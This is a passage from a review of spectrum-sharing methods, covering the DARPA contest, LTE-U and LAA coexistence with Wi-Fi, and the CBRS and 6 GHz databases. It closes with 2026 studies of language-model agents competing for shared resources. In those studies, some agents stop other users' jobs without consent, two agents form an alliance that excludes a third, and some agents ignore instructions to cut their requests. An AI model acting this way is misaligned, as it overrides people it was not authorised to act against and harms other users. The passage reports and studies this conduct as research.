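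All teams used one policy and benefited from the same outcome, so this was a form of common training, as in Naparstek and Cohen's system. The experiment shows that a learned policy can divide a real band's capacity better than equal shares do when the teams' interests agree. Shea and Wong did not test the policy against different designs or teams that wanted to win, and they leave those tests to later work.

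### Incumbents protected and spectrum shared in seconds

The contest achieved much of what DARPA wanted despite the aggressive tactics. Shea concludes that different autonomous networks can divide spectrum among themselves within seconds, without central control. He compares this with a time scale of one day for the database system that manages the American 3.5 gigahertz band. He also reports that the networks could handle surges in traffic and protect incumbents with acceptable efficiency.

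To avoid interfering with an incumbent radar, for example, Zylinium's network predicted when the radar would be off. The radar reported how much interference it was receiving, and the gateway used these reports to detect when it was switched off and to look for a repeating pattern. In one match, the gateway found a 6-second cycle, divided it into tenth-of-a-second intervals, and signaled to the other radios which intervals were safe for transmission. When five copies of Zylinium's network shared the hardest radar scenario, all five passed the scoring threshold.

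Other incumbents only received signals. If one reported too much interference, Zylinium's radios stopped all transmissions except two short control messages per second from the gateway, and resumed when the problem ended. Like the aggressive modes, these protections were programmed.

Protecting an incumbent was partly a collective task, because one network could undo the others' restraint. Shea shows two matches with a vehicle radar. The networks protected the radar in one match, but protection failed in the other because of another team.

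Estimates of the overall gain are less certain. RCR Wireless' *DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* reports that competitors fitted 3.5 times as many signals into the spectrum as current methods can, but gives no calculation for this figure. Jameel and colleagues give more direct evidence of conditions in the last two rounds of practice matches before the final, when Purdue's radios could not decode 33 and 27 per cent, respectively, of the frames (blocks of data) they detected. Rival networks can cause such errors, but so can weak signals, and Purdue was choosing channels partly at random in the first of these rounds.

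Shea considers the technology sufficient for this kind of sharing but lists several problems the contest left open, including privacy, security, how to give networks an incentive to share, and how to enforce the rules on those that do not.

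## Rules that keep order in real shared bands

Neighbouring Wi-Fi networks share channels every day without reaching the deadlock that theory predicts for selfish radios. Learning has little to do with this, because most deployed devices follow fixed protocols that engineers wrote and owners rarely change. Their record is therefore evidence of how fixed rules work, not of how learning radios would behave.

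The owner of a Wi-Fi station could shorten its waiting time, as the cheaters in Čagalj and colleagues' simulations did, but few owners have the skill or a strong enough reason. A phone company has more skill and a stronger reason, and it can choose an access rule for thousands of base stations at once. This started to matter in practice in the mid-2010s, when mobile carriers wanted to use the 5 gigahertz band, which Wi-Fi already used.

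### Two ways for phone networks to share with Wi-Fi

Engineers designed LTE, the fourth-generation mobile standard, for licensed spectrum, where each carrier has exclusive use of its frequencies. The carrier's base station schedules every transmission and does not need to check whether other transmitters are using the channel. If an LTE base station transmitted continuously on a Wi-Fi channel, nearby Wi-Fi stations would find the channel busy and keep waiting. Carriers still had a strong reason to use the Wi-Fi band because, as CommLawBlog's *Wi-Fi Holds Its Breath as FCC OKs LTE-U* (2017) explains, it was free and their own frequencies had been expensive at auction.

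One version, called LTE-U, alternates between transmitting and staying silent. According to Microwave Journal's *FCC authorizes first LTE-U devices, T-Mobile plans initial deployment this spring*, it looks for the least-used channels and transmits less when Wi-Fi demand rises. For example, a base station might transmit for 40 milliseconds and stay silent for 40, then transmit for only 20 of every 80 milliseconds when more Wi-Fi stations become active.

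LTE-U starts its turn without checking whether a Wi-Fi packet is in progress, so it can destroy that packet. The Wi-Fi station treats the loss as a collision and doubles its contention window, which makes it slower to use the next silent period. The carrier's own software also estimates how much time Wi-Fi needs, and the carrier benefits from a low estimate.

The other version, licensed-assisted access (LAA), listens before it transmits, much as Wi-Fi does. 3GPP, the body that writes mobile standards, specified it in 2016. Sathya, Rochman and Ghosh (2021) compare the two sets of rules in *Hidden-nodes in coexisting LAA & Wi-Fi*. The table gives signal strength in dBm, a scale on which an increase of 10 means ten times the power.

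| | LAA | Wi-Fi |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for the other system's signal above | −72 dBm | −62 dBm |
| Waits for a signal of its own kind above | −72 dBm | −82 dBm |
| Longest transmission of ordinary data beside the other system | 8 ms | 2.5 ms |
| Lengthens its wait after | 80 per cent of a batch of replies report failure | one failed transmission |

To make a Wi-Fi station give way, an LAA signal must be a hundred times stronger than a signal from another Wi-Fi station would need to be. LAA can also transmit for longer each time it wins the channel. If an LAA base station and a Wi-Fi station won the channel equally often and always used the full time allowed, LAA would account for 76 per cent of their combined transmission time.

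Unlike Wi-Fi, LAA can also fall back on the carrier's licensed frequencies. It uses the unlicensed band only to send data to phones and sends everything else over the licensed frequencies.

### What counts as fair, and what happened to Wi-Fi

3GPP intended an LAA network to harm a Wi-Fi network no more than a second Wi-Fi network would. *Analytical Modeling of Wi-Fi and LTE-LAA Coexistence* (2018) describes a split among researchers, with some finding that the proposed rules could achieve this and others finding serious harm to Wi-Fi.

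Both could be right, because the result depends on the settings. In a test reported in *Revisiting LTE LAA* (2019), a Wi-Fi station received 67 megabits per second when it had the channel to itself, so its fair share was half that, or 33.5. When the LAA cell carried traffic of one common class, Wi-Fi got about its fair share or slightly more. With a class that limited LAA to much shorter transmissions, Wi-Fi got 60 per cent more than its fair share. With a third class, it got 22 per cent less, though according to the paper, real networks should never send large amounts of data in that class.

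Sathya and colleagues measured a much worse case in Chicago. They put three Wi-Fi access points inside a university bookshop, facing a working AT&T base station on a pole outside. Neither system received the other's signal strongly enough to wait for it, but phones between them received both signals. Engineers call this the hidden-node problem. Wi-Fi networks usually handle it among themselves with a short request and reply that signal every other Wi-Fi device in range not to transmit, but an LAA base station cannot decode these messages.

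In the best outdoor conditions, Wi-Fi throughput was 97 per cent lower when LAA was also active than when Wi-Fi had the band to itself. LAA's throughput fell by 35 per cent. The researchers had stopped the access points from moving to other channels, so an ordinary Wi-Fi network might have lost less. All the phones were also outdoors, while most Wi-Fi users are indoors.

The base station received the three access points' signals at −77, −80 and −81 dBm and ignored them because its threshold was −72 dBm. With a threshold of −82 dBm, which Wi-Fi stations use for one another, it would have waited for all three. Its own signal was no stronger than −84 dBm at the access points where the researchers could measure it, so those access points would still not have waited for it. In earlier work, the same group had concluded that total throughput improves if both systems use −82 dBm.

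### How testing and standards settled the dispute

Wi-Fi, like any unlicensed technology, had no right to protection from interference. As CommLawBlog points out, the FCC therefore did not require a new device to coexist well with Wi-Fi before certifying it.

Consumer groups feared deliberate harm as well as careless design. New America's Open Technology Institute had warned that Verizon and other carriers had every incentive to undermine Wi-Fi, because people would then pay for mobile data instead of using Wi-Fi for free, as New America recounts in its *WiFu Statement on Wi-Fi Alliance LTE-U Coexistence Test Plan*. A carrier that did this would profit from the harm itself, as some teams could in DARPA's final.

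The Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry body that certifies Wi-Fi products, wanted the power to approve or reject LTE-U products itself, according to eWeek's *FCC Okays Limited Testing of LTE-U by Qualcomm, Verizon*. It did not get that power, but in September 2016 it published a test plan that companies from both sides had negotiated. Rob Alderfer of CableLabs, the cable industry's research organisation, lists its main checks in *A Milestone in Wi-Fi / LTE-U Coexistence* (2016):

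- whether an LTE-U device chooses the least-used channel
- whether a new Wi-Fi network can get onto a channel that LTE-U is already using
- how much LTE-U reduces Wi-Fi's speed and increases its delays
- whether LTE-U adjusts as Wi-Fi use changes

Alderfer calls the plan a compromise and notes that it left out some tests CableLabs had considered important. The compromises alarmed New America.

The FCC authorised the first LTE-U devices, from Ericsson and Nokia, in February 2017. It repeated that coexistence was not required but mentioned that the devices had passed the industry's tests. Next TV's *FCC Approves LTE-U Devices* quotes a coalition of Wi-Fi supporters as saying that manufacturers had first applied two years earlier and that the FCC had encouraged a joint plan "instead of regulating". The delay probably gave the manufacturers a reason to accept tests that the law did not require.

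European rules also put pressure on the carriers. They require devices in the 5 gigahertz band to listen before transmitting, so carriers could not use LTE-U in Europe in its original form. LAA offered manufacturers one design for the American and European markets. By 2021, as Sathya and colleagues describe, carriers were deploying LAA widely in large American cities. Their Chicago measurements came after the agreement on a common access rule, so the agreement had not ensured fair sharing in every location.

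### Asking a central system for spectrum

Listening cannot protect a receiver that the transmitter has no way of detecting. A central system can do so if it knows where everyone is. In the American 3.5 gigahertz band, officially the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS), commercial databases called spectrum access systems decide which devices may transmit. The FCC's rules and the industry's protocol lead a new base station through these steps:

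1. The operator installs a certified model and registers it with an access system. The registration includes the device's identity, position and antenna details, which a trained installer must usually confirm for outdoor equipment.
2. The device requests a range of frequencies and a power level.
3. The system calculates whether the transmission would disturb an incumbent or, if the request comes from a general user, who pays nothing for access, a holder of a priority licence.
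4. If the request passes, the device receives a grant. It must then contact the system regularly, and each reply permits it to continue or orders it to stop.
5. If coastal sensors detect a military radar, they activate a protection area. The system then has five minutes to suspend the devices that would interfere or move them to other frequencies. This applies to priority licensees as well as general users.

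Shea's one-day time scale for this system therefore fits the approval of new grants but not radar protection. It fits grants because the companies that run access systems exchange and reconcile their records overnight.

If a sensor cannot detect whether a radar is active, the system automatically switches on the radar's protection area. A power cut at the sensors can therefore restrict newcomers as much as a fleet of ships would. In July 2026, Federated Wireless, which runs an access system, warned that Tropical Storm Bertha might disable sensors near the Gulf coast. This could have affected about 60,000 devices and disconnected millions of customers who might need service during the storm.

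The FCC's *Federated Wireless, Inc. Expedited Request for Emergency Waiver* (2026) let the company treat the protection areas as inactive during an outage for at most about two weeks, but required it to activate them immediately if the government told it to. The order cites 16 similar waivers since September 2022, and the FCC granted another in September 2026. The automatic rule assumes that a radar may be operating undetected when a sensor is down, and it works partly because officials can suspend it when acting on that assumption would do more harm than good.

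CBRS does much less to settle conflicts among its general users, who make up the free tier and have no right to protection from one another. Neenan (2026), in *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says*, reports that 96.3 per cent of the band's radios used this tier in July 2026. Most radios in the band therefore lack the protection that holders of priority licences have, which raised $4.6 billion at auction.

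Keller and Heckman's *Communications and Technology Alert* reports more than 440,000 CBRS devices and 1.3 million spectrum grants in May 2026. But the band depends on few administrators. Google, one of six companies that the FCC had authorised to run an access system, will close its service on 10 June 2027. Neenan's *CBRS Users Should Plan Early for a Spectrum Manager Switch, Federated Says* (2026) reports that Federated already had about 85 per cent of the market in June 2026. Federated warned that a last-minute rush of Google's customers could interrupt service. Independent radios do not face this risk because they have no administrator.

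### A simpler database at 6 gigahertz

At 6 gigahertz, the main incumbents are fixed microwave links, whose positions and frequencies are in the FCC's licensing records. An automated frequency coordination system can therefore protect them without sensors. A standard-power Wi-Fi access point reports its identity, position and antenna height. The system calculates the interference that each nearby link would receive, then returns a list of permitted frequencies with a maximum power for each. The access point must get a new list every day. If it cannot reach the system, it may transmit only until the end of the following day.

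This system does not divide spectrum among Wi-Fi networks. Two neighbouring networks may receive identical lists and choose the same channel, which they then share by listening and waiting as usual. Low-power indoor devices don't need to consult the system, because walls and low power limit their interference.

In January 2026 the FCC created another category, "geofenced variable power" devices (NAPCO, *FCC Issues Fourth Report and Order and Third Further Notice*). These may operate outdoors at higher power than earlier low-power devices if they avoid certain frequencies in zones around licensed links. *Spectrum supercycle* (Blackman, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the British regulator Ofcom was still trying to balance mobile networks and Wi-Fi in the upper part of the band.

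### What each tool has to observe and enforce

The cases above combine several methods of control, which need different information:

| Tool | What someone must observe | What someone must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Etiquette rules | Each device checks whether the channel is busy at its own location | Devices wait when the rule requires it |
| Certification | A laboratory tests the device before sale | Sellers offer only approved models, and nobody alters them to break the rules |
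| Central allocation | An administrator knows where devices are, what they may use and when incumbents are active | Devices stop or move when told |
| Prices or licences | A seller or licence holder knows who may transmit where | Users pay, and outsiders stay off the frequencies |

Etiquette rules need the least information, but a victim of interference often cannot tell who broke them. In *Sharing Spectrum through Spectrum Policy Reform and Cognitive Radio*, written around 2008, Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University argues that regulators therefore rely mainly on keeping unsuitable devices off the market. Once people have bought unlicensed devices, it is difficult to find the one that is misbehaving.

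Central allocation makes devices easier to identify because each one registers before it transmits, but an order to stop works only if the device complies. CBRS therefore also relies on certification. The Wireless Innovation Forum's *Inside the CBRS Ecosystem* (2025) reports more than 350 approved device models and more than 5,900 certified installers.

Peha notes that a company with an exclusive licence has a reason to look for intruders because it suffers directly from them. In a band shared by equals, everyone benefits when one user reports a violation, but each user would rather leave the reporting to others. Prices can reduce demand without anyone having to identify who caused the congestion, but it is hard to sell access for milliseconds or for a single street. Buyers in different places may not compete at all, and their requests rarely arrive at the same moment. Repeated auctions also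 create the opportunities for collusion described earlier.

Some designs combine etiquette with prices. *Enhancing Spectrum's Value*, an FCC working paper, tested access rules in economic experiments. The kind of etiquette most unlicensed equipment uses captured 42 per cent of the spectrum's possible value on average, and a rule that used market information captured 70 per cent. According to the paper, the comparison applies to real bands only if the experiments closely resembled them.

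### The case for a commons and the case for property

Supporters of property rights argue that users have an incentive to overuse whatever is free. In the power contest described earlier, network A gained 0.08 by invading B's half of the band, and B lost 2.27. A company that owned both networks would not make that trade. If the networks had separate owners with enforceable rights, A would have to buy B's permission, and no price would be acceptable to both.

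Hazlett (2004) argues in *Spectrum Tragedies* that unlicensed bands give rights to so many people that efficient use becomes impossible, which he calls a tragedy of the commons. He also blames regulators for the opposite failure in licensed bands, where restrictions on what licence holders may do or sell leave spectrum idle. He therefore calls for owners who can change how they use their spectrum and trade the right to use it, rather than for old-fashioned licensing.

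The best argument for a commons is the cost of getting permission. People may use a cordless phone or a group of laptops anywhere, and negotiating for spectrum over the few metres these devices cover could cost more than the equipment. Peha credits unlicensed bands with much innovation for this reason. Exclusive licences also leave spectrum idle when their holders have nothing to send, as the FCC task force had suspected. PolicyTracker, a spectrum policy publication, also objects that the tragedy of the commons was originally an argument about pastures and that its author later recanted.

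Peha warns that designers of unlicensed devices may make them "greedy", using more power, bandwidth or time than they need, because their own customers benefit while the interference affects other people. He and a colleague analysed an American band from the 1990s in which every device had to listen before transmitting. In some conditions, a device could improve its own performance by holding the channel for longer than it needed. The best strategy for a neighbouring device was then to be considerably greedier still, which could lead to an escalation that harmed everyone.

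An etiquette rule that covers only when a device may start transmitting can therefore leave it free to compete over how long it continues. LAA prevents this with an 8-millisecond limit, though that is more than three times Wi-Fi's limit for ordinary data. Peha suggests requiring a longer silence after a device transmits for a long time or at high power. The alternative is to keep the band lightly used, for example through power limits, so that a greedy device gains little. Low power also explains part of Wi-Fi's success, because it limits how many neighbours can interfere with one another.

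It also matters how many users there are and how often they meet. Peha describes American police and fire services that share pools of channels through trunking, which assigns a free channel whenever someone needs one. There have been relatively few complaints about agencies taking more than they need. The same small group of agencies meets repeatedly, and each wants the others to succeed. This resembles the repeated game in which networks can sustain a split, except that the agencies' interests are closer and people rather than software decide how much to use.

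Mobile carriers would be less suited to such a pool. Peha expects some might transmit needlessly to deprive rivals of spectrum. A carrier would also have less reason to build extra towers, which save spectrum, if its competitors shared the savings. He proposes giving each carrier control of part of the band and letting carriers trade access quickly.

Sharing arrangements also create new incumbents. Peha observes that groups campaign for easy access to a band and later fight to keep newcomers out. CBRS users now fear an auction of the band or higher power limits for other users. Two US senators, Lujan and Fischer (2026), urged the FCC to keep the band dependable in its present form because a federal broadband programme relies on it.

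### When a device changes after approval

Certification works best when a device behaves the same way after sale as it did in the laboratory. Software updates make that less certain, and learning makes it less certain still, because the device may change its behaviour without an update. Peha also points out that the more a device reacts to its neighbours, the more situations a laboratory would have to test. Testing one learning radio might reveal little about how ten of them would behave in the same room.

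His preferred safeguard is a limiter, a part of the hardware or operating system that ordinary software cannot alter. The regulator would approve the limiter and worry less about the rest of the device. For instance, a learning radio could choose its own channel and timing while the limiter capped its power and the length of each transmission. The limiter could also stop the radio if it had not received the latest rules.

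Mosleh, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Spectrum Access with Reinforcement Learning for Unlicensed Access*, simulated a similar division of labour, though without a limiter. LAA and Wi-Fi transmitters learned which part of the band to use but kept their fixed protocols for sharing it. Their total throughput came reasonably close to the best found by exhaustive search. Such a design would not prevent learners from settling on an unfair choice of channels, and the simulation did not include owners who wanted to remove the restrictions.

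The FCC requires makers of 5 gigahertz devices to prevent outsiders from reprogramming them to exceed their certified limits. Those limits cover frequency and power, but the United States has no general rule that a device in this band must wait for its neighbours. The FCC asked in 2003 whether it should adopt an etiquette for unlicensed bands and later declined, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Rejects an Unlicensed Spectrum Etiquette*. A device that learned to wait less than the Wi-Fi standard requires could therefore stay within its certified limits in the United States, but in Europe it would risk breaking the binding requirement to listen before transmitting.

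More recent American proposals address a different problem, which is keeping equipment out of the country when the FCC considers its supplier a security risk. In 2026 the FCC asked for comments on time limits for equipment authorisations and on making manufacturers disclose the components of their software, according to Nelson Mullins' *FCC Download* (2026). These measures could make updated devices easier to track, but they don't test how a device shares a channel. No regulator appears to have adopted a certification test specifically for learned access behaviour. Shea lists certification and the monitoring of rules among the remaining tasks for networks like those in DARPA's contest.

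Central systems are easier to retest because there are only a few of them. In 2024, the CBRS industry and federal agencies agreed on less cautious assumptions about how far signals travel and how much power devices typically use. New America's *CBRS 2.0 FAQ* explains that each administrator had to show the FCC and two other federal bodies that its system applied the changes correctly. One approved update could then change how hundreds of thousands of devices were treated without anyone recertifying them.

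These central systems are now starting to use AI too. Telecompaper's *Federated Wireless taps physical AI to maximise CBRS spectrum efficiencies* reports that Federated is using AI models of how signals travel to help allocate capacity. In May 2026, the Wireless Innovation Forum, which develops the CBRS standards, scheduled its first workshop on AI agents in spectrum management. A learned model inside an access system has an advantage over many separate learners because it can take all registered devices into account and an administrator can check its decisions against fixed protection rules. But an error in the model could affect every device that depends on it.

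## Language-model agents that contest a shared resource

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses the actions. In 2026 several research groups put such agents in situations much like those of the radios, where several users share a limited resource and often cannot communicate. Their experiments test fairly directly whether overuse, oscillation and exclusion recur when the agents are models trained on text instead of radios that learn from their own transmissions.

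### Seven small models and one resource

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents compete for a resource that could serve between one and six of them per round. In each round, an agent either requested access or held back. Agents knew how many had requested access in recent rounds, but not the capacity or the total number of agents. An agent that requested access scored 1 if total demand stayed within capacity and −1 if it did not, while an agent that held back scored the opposite.

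The agents ran on old and very small models (GPT-2, Pythia and OPT), which simply predicted the next number in the list. Johnson's code turned each prediction into a forecast, the probability that the next round's demand would fit within the capacity. It then combined the forecast with a number p, the agent's disposition:

probability of a request = p × forecast + (1 − p) × (1 − forecast)

If the forecast is 0.7, an agent with p = 1 follows it and makes a request with probability 0.7. An agent with p = 0 does the reverse and makes a request with probability 0.3.

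Johnson compared five populations:

- agents that flip coins, each making a request with probability C/N, the capacity divided by the number of agents
- identical models that learn
- different models that do not learn
- different models that learn
- different models that learn and form groups

The agents learn through small random changes to p. Extra code lets them form groups, which Johnson calls tribes. Agents join others with a similar p and leave when their loyalty to the group falls.

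An overload is a round in which demand exceeds capacity. When capacity was below about half the number of agents, the coin-flippers had the fewest overloads and the identical learners had the most. Learners that used different models also overloaded the resource often, but less often if they formed groups. With more capacity, the order changed. These learners then had almost no overloads, and forming groups made their results slightly worse.

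Group sizes explain much of this. The seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and a single agent. The possible swings in demand grow with the sum of the squared group sizes, which is 49 if all seven move together but 19 for groups of three, three and one. Groups therefore limit the worst surges when the resource is scarce. When it is plentiful, agents that would otherwise have spread their requests more evenly still move together because of their groups. In a test with 15 agents, forming groups cut the overload rate by 12 percentage points at a capacity of six and raised it by 9 points at a capacity of ten.

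Johnson's practical example is seven electric cars that share charging points. With two points, the capacity-to-agents ratio is 2/7, or 0.29, and a group of three cars overloads them whenever its members arrive together. With five points, the ratio is 0.71, and one group and the one ungrouped car can charge at the same time. Johnson concludes that the cars should run identical cheap software when there are two points and diverse models that learn when there are five.

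That advice depends heavily on the baseline. The coin-flippers request a charging point with probability C/N, which gives them the benefit of two numbers the other agents do not know. Their expected demand always equals the capacity, so they would overload two charging points in 32 per cent of rounds and five points in 36 per cent. The agents that formed groups instead kept their average demand at about three or four even when the capacity was higher, so they avoided overload partly by leaving charging points idle.

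Johnson also reports that some agents profited while the system failed. At a capacity of one, agents that followed their forecasts and formed groups won 84 per cent of the time, although the resource overloaded in 92 per cent of rounds. But an agent also wins by holding back during an overload, and nearly all of these wins must have come that way. The winners mostly stayed away from a resource nobody could use, whereas the selfish bandit radio kept the best channel for itself.

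None of the five populations used a more intelligent model than the others, despite the paper's title. Johnson relies on a companion study for the title's claim.

### Larger models that know the capacity

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) used commercial models and gave them more information. Three or four agents shared a resource that could serve one or two of them. The prompt stated the number of agents and the resource's capacity, and the agents also saw attendance figures for the last five to ten rounds. The scoring was the same as in Johnson's experiment. The 43 runs lasted 30 to 100 rounds each.

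When four agents shared a resource with a capacity of two, a group of large models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded it in 72.5 per cent of rounds. Smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8 per cent, and agents that flipped fair coins would do so in 31 per cent.

Agents could achieve the coin-flip figure, but selfish agents have no particular reason to. An agent that makes a request wins if at most one of the other three does too, and an agent that holds back wins if all three make requests. These chances are equal when every agent makes a request with probability 0.65, which is a Nash equilibrium and produces overload in 57 per cent of rounds. The small models did about as badly as this equilibrium, and the large ones did clearly worse.

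Size may not have caused the difference. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities the prompts gave the agents. Some of their figures are also hard to reconcile. An overload requires requests from at least three of the four agents, so with overloads in 72.5 per cent of rounds, the average agent must have contributed to overload in at least 54 per cent of rounds. Yet 19 of the 20 agents in the four-agent runs with large models fell into a category whose members contributed to overload in only 21 per cent of rounds on average. The two figures cannot both be right if they come from the same runs.

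The personality prompts had a large effect. With three large-model agents and a capacity of one, the overload rates were:

| Prompt given to all three agents | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Cautious, avoids crowds | 25% |
| Does the opposite of most people | 70% |
| Believes that patterns repeat | 81% |
| Optimistic | 89% |

Agents that each made requests at random with probability 1/3 would overload the resource in 26 per cent of rounds, and the agents given a sentence about caution did as well as that. One sentence describing an agent's personality therefore mattered more than model size appeared to.

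By Mori and Johnson's own measure, the agents in these four groups acted almost independently. The optimists overloaded the resource because each made a request about nine times out of ten, like radios that transmit too often on a crowded channel. Mori and Johnson instead explain the overload by saying that similar models reason alike and so make requests at the same moment. If the choices of N agents have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of total demand is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent agents.

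The groups in this study also differ in kind, because they are types of behaviour, and the study does not show agents forming alliances. The agents could not communicate or identify one another. Mori and Johnson sorted 154 agents from all the runs into three types afterwards, according to how they had behaved. Nearly half requested the resource in about 85 per cent of rounds and rarely got it. A quarter seldom requested it, and their longest wait for it averaged 74 rounds. The rest made moderate use of it and did best.

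### A server that slows down for everyone

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a resource that agents can request in different amounts. Five agents shared a server with a capacity of 20 TFLOPS (trillion operations per second), and in each round each agent asked for between 2 and 8. If the total exceeded 20, the server cut every allocation:

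computing power received = request × (20 ÷ total requests)²

If all five ask for 4, each receives 4. If one then asks for 8, it receives 5.6 and the others receive 2.8 each. If all five ask for 8, each receives 2, and half the server's capacity is lost. Asking for 8 gives an agent the most computing power whatever the others do, so if computing power is all that counts, this is a prisoner's dilemma like the power contest between two networks.

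The prompts also asked the agents to avoid triggering the cuts. One version put the agent's own task first, another put the limit first, and the third gave no priority. The server's efficiency was lowest when the prompt put the agent's own task first, but no version eliminated the cuts. Some agents refused to lower their requests even though they received a report on allocations and losses after every round. Huang and colleagues conclude that such systems may need hard limits or stronger coordination mechanisms. Each version ran only three times, for five rounds each time, which is enough to show that the problem occurs but not to show whether the agents would eventually have solved it.

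In another of their experiments, two agents shut out a third. Agents A, B and C queued for one processor to run identical jobs, each with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. Only 20 low-priced hours were available, enough for two jobs. An agent that had just finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. A used this power in four of six trials and never chose B. When the favour was free, A and C tended to alternate until both had finished, and B could not complete its job. C said it returned the favour partly to "solidify a powerful alliance".

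This resembles two radios whose turn-taking excludes a third, but the rules left the agents few good alternatives. If they had kept to the original queue, all three would have finished the long stage within 18 hours, and none could have afforded the short stage at the higher price. The alliance therefore completed two jobs instead of none, but left B worse off. Charging $80 per favour made the alliance temporary and reduced failures of this kind.

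### New capacity that agents crowd onto

A group can also underuse a resource that has just become more plentiful. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. Each agent had four rounds to finish its job. In the main experiments, A was out of service for the first two rounds. The status report was always two rounds old, so it still listed A as unavailable after A had recovered.

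Many agents did not try A again until someone told them that recovery was possible. In one version of the test, a 69-word explanation cut the share of deadlines that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna missed from 61 to 7 per cent. A reminder of similar length about the existing rules cut it only to 52 per cent.

To study what happens after a discovery, the researchers set up a final round with nine unfinished jobs and told every agent that a request to A had just succeeded. The best split would have completed eight jobs, six on A and two on B. In four of the five models, nearly every agent chose A, so they completed about six jobs and left B idle. The agents running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favored B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9 jobs on average.

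The agents underused the servers because they all crowded onto one and left the other empty, not out of restraint. Selfishness does not explain the crowding either, because any agent could have gained by switching. If the other eight agents choose server A, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of success on A but is certain to succeed on B. At the selfish equilibrium, each agent would choose A with probability 0.81, and the group would complete 7.3 jobs on average.

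The cause is closer to the one that kept identical bandit radios colliding. All nine agents received the same prompt, so each had the same probability of choosing A, which was close to 1 for most models. Telling them how many jobs remained did not solve the problem.

Giving each agent a different random number sometimes raised the number of completed jobs, even without any instruction on how to use it. The average rose from 6.0 to 7.3 jobs with GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.0 to 7.3 with Gemini. The numbers had to differ between agents; when all nine received the same number, Sol completed only 5.1 jobs on average. Claude Haiku 5.5 agents kept choosing A whatever their numbers were, but they split between A and B when a rule told agents with numbers below 0.22 to use B and all others to use A. Under that rule, both Sol and Haiku completed about 7.5 jobs.

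The experiment also reproduced the oscillation of radios that react to the same information. When both servers worked from the start and the Luna agents saw how many requests each server had received, all 16 agents in each of the 12 groups chose A. The ten whose requests failed then moved to B, and the eight still waiting moved back to A. Agents that could not see the counts finished sooner. During an outage, however, agents could tell from the counts that A was working again, and in one test with Haiku, seeing them cut missed deadlines from 74 to 20 per cent.

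Crowding does not always waste capacity. Haiku's agents still all chose A when six jobs were left instead of nine, or when there was one more round to go, and they lost nothing in either case.

### One agent per user or one agent for all

Ezaki and colleagues suggest that a coordinating AI could assign each job to a server. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared such a coordinator with teams in which every user had a separate agent. They used up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and tasks closer to real work than the games above.

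In one task, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. In one scenario, four users had 92 jobs that would need 288 million tokens, and the budget was 100 million. The agents had to work out from their users' messages which jobs mattered most. The table gives the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the best possible result, averaged over all scenarios:

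| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator for all users | 64 | 32 |
| One agent per user, with messages | 30 | 12 |
| One agent per user, without messages | 7 | 2 |

Inactivity was a problem as well as too much activity. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Larger teams also scored lower when they used more of the budget on work that was never finished, which, like a collision, uses capacity and delivers nothing.

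GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back another user's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a rise in total value may hide a loss to the user whose job was stopped. Another language model judged consent, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones.

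The coordinator in this comparison differs from separate agents in two ways, since it sees every request and works for every user. Paliskara and colleagues partly separated these differences by adding a team leader that directed the others while each user kept a separate agent. When the leader was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. In a related task where programmers' agents competed to have their code tested before a deadline, Opus teams did about as well without a leader if every agent knew the order of priority. Much of the loss therefore came from not having an agreed ranking, which is easier to fix than a real conflict of interest.

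### When messages and rules help

Messages between agents raised the results of both Claude models about fivefold in the token task, but could worsen results in a simulated clinic. In the clinic, each patient's agent tried to get an urgent appointment in a full calendar and had to find a new time for whoever lost a slot. All agents could read shared patient notes. On comparable runs, Opus teams succeeded in 81 per cent of cases without direct messages and 69.5 per cent with them.

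More precise instructions helped more than messages did. Agents had often put urgent patients on a waiting list or booked them for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. When the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on what it heard from relatives and book before ending the call, Opus's success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent with the coordinator.

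Messages also fail if nobody reads them in time. When agents filled a shared food order or booked a trip, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the relevant request, but the request was in the text it was working from only 47 to 67 per cent of the time. Written rules against overriding others or ordering too early improved the results but did not stop the overriding. A technical block worked better. When researchers reran failed Opus attempts and prevented agents from ordering until they had read all their messages, 73 per cent met the request, compared with 45.5 per cent of reruns without the block. The block works like an etiquette rule that forces a radio to listen before it transmits.

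Huang and colleagues' server results and the tests of remedies for price collusion in *Institutional AI* both fit the contrast between a rule in the prompt and a rule in the system.

### Resources that take time to recover

A radio channel is fully usable again after a collision, whereas heavy use of a fish stock or energy reserve leaves less for later. The best-known early test of language models on this kind of resource is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. Its agents decide how much to take from a shared fishery, pasture or similar resource that regrows between rounds. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource, and the others failed mostly because they could not reason about the long-term consequences of what they took. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) recounts that communication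 reduced overuse in GovSim, and describes later work by Gupta and colleagues in which agents that could learn from and punish one another developed cooperative norms.

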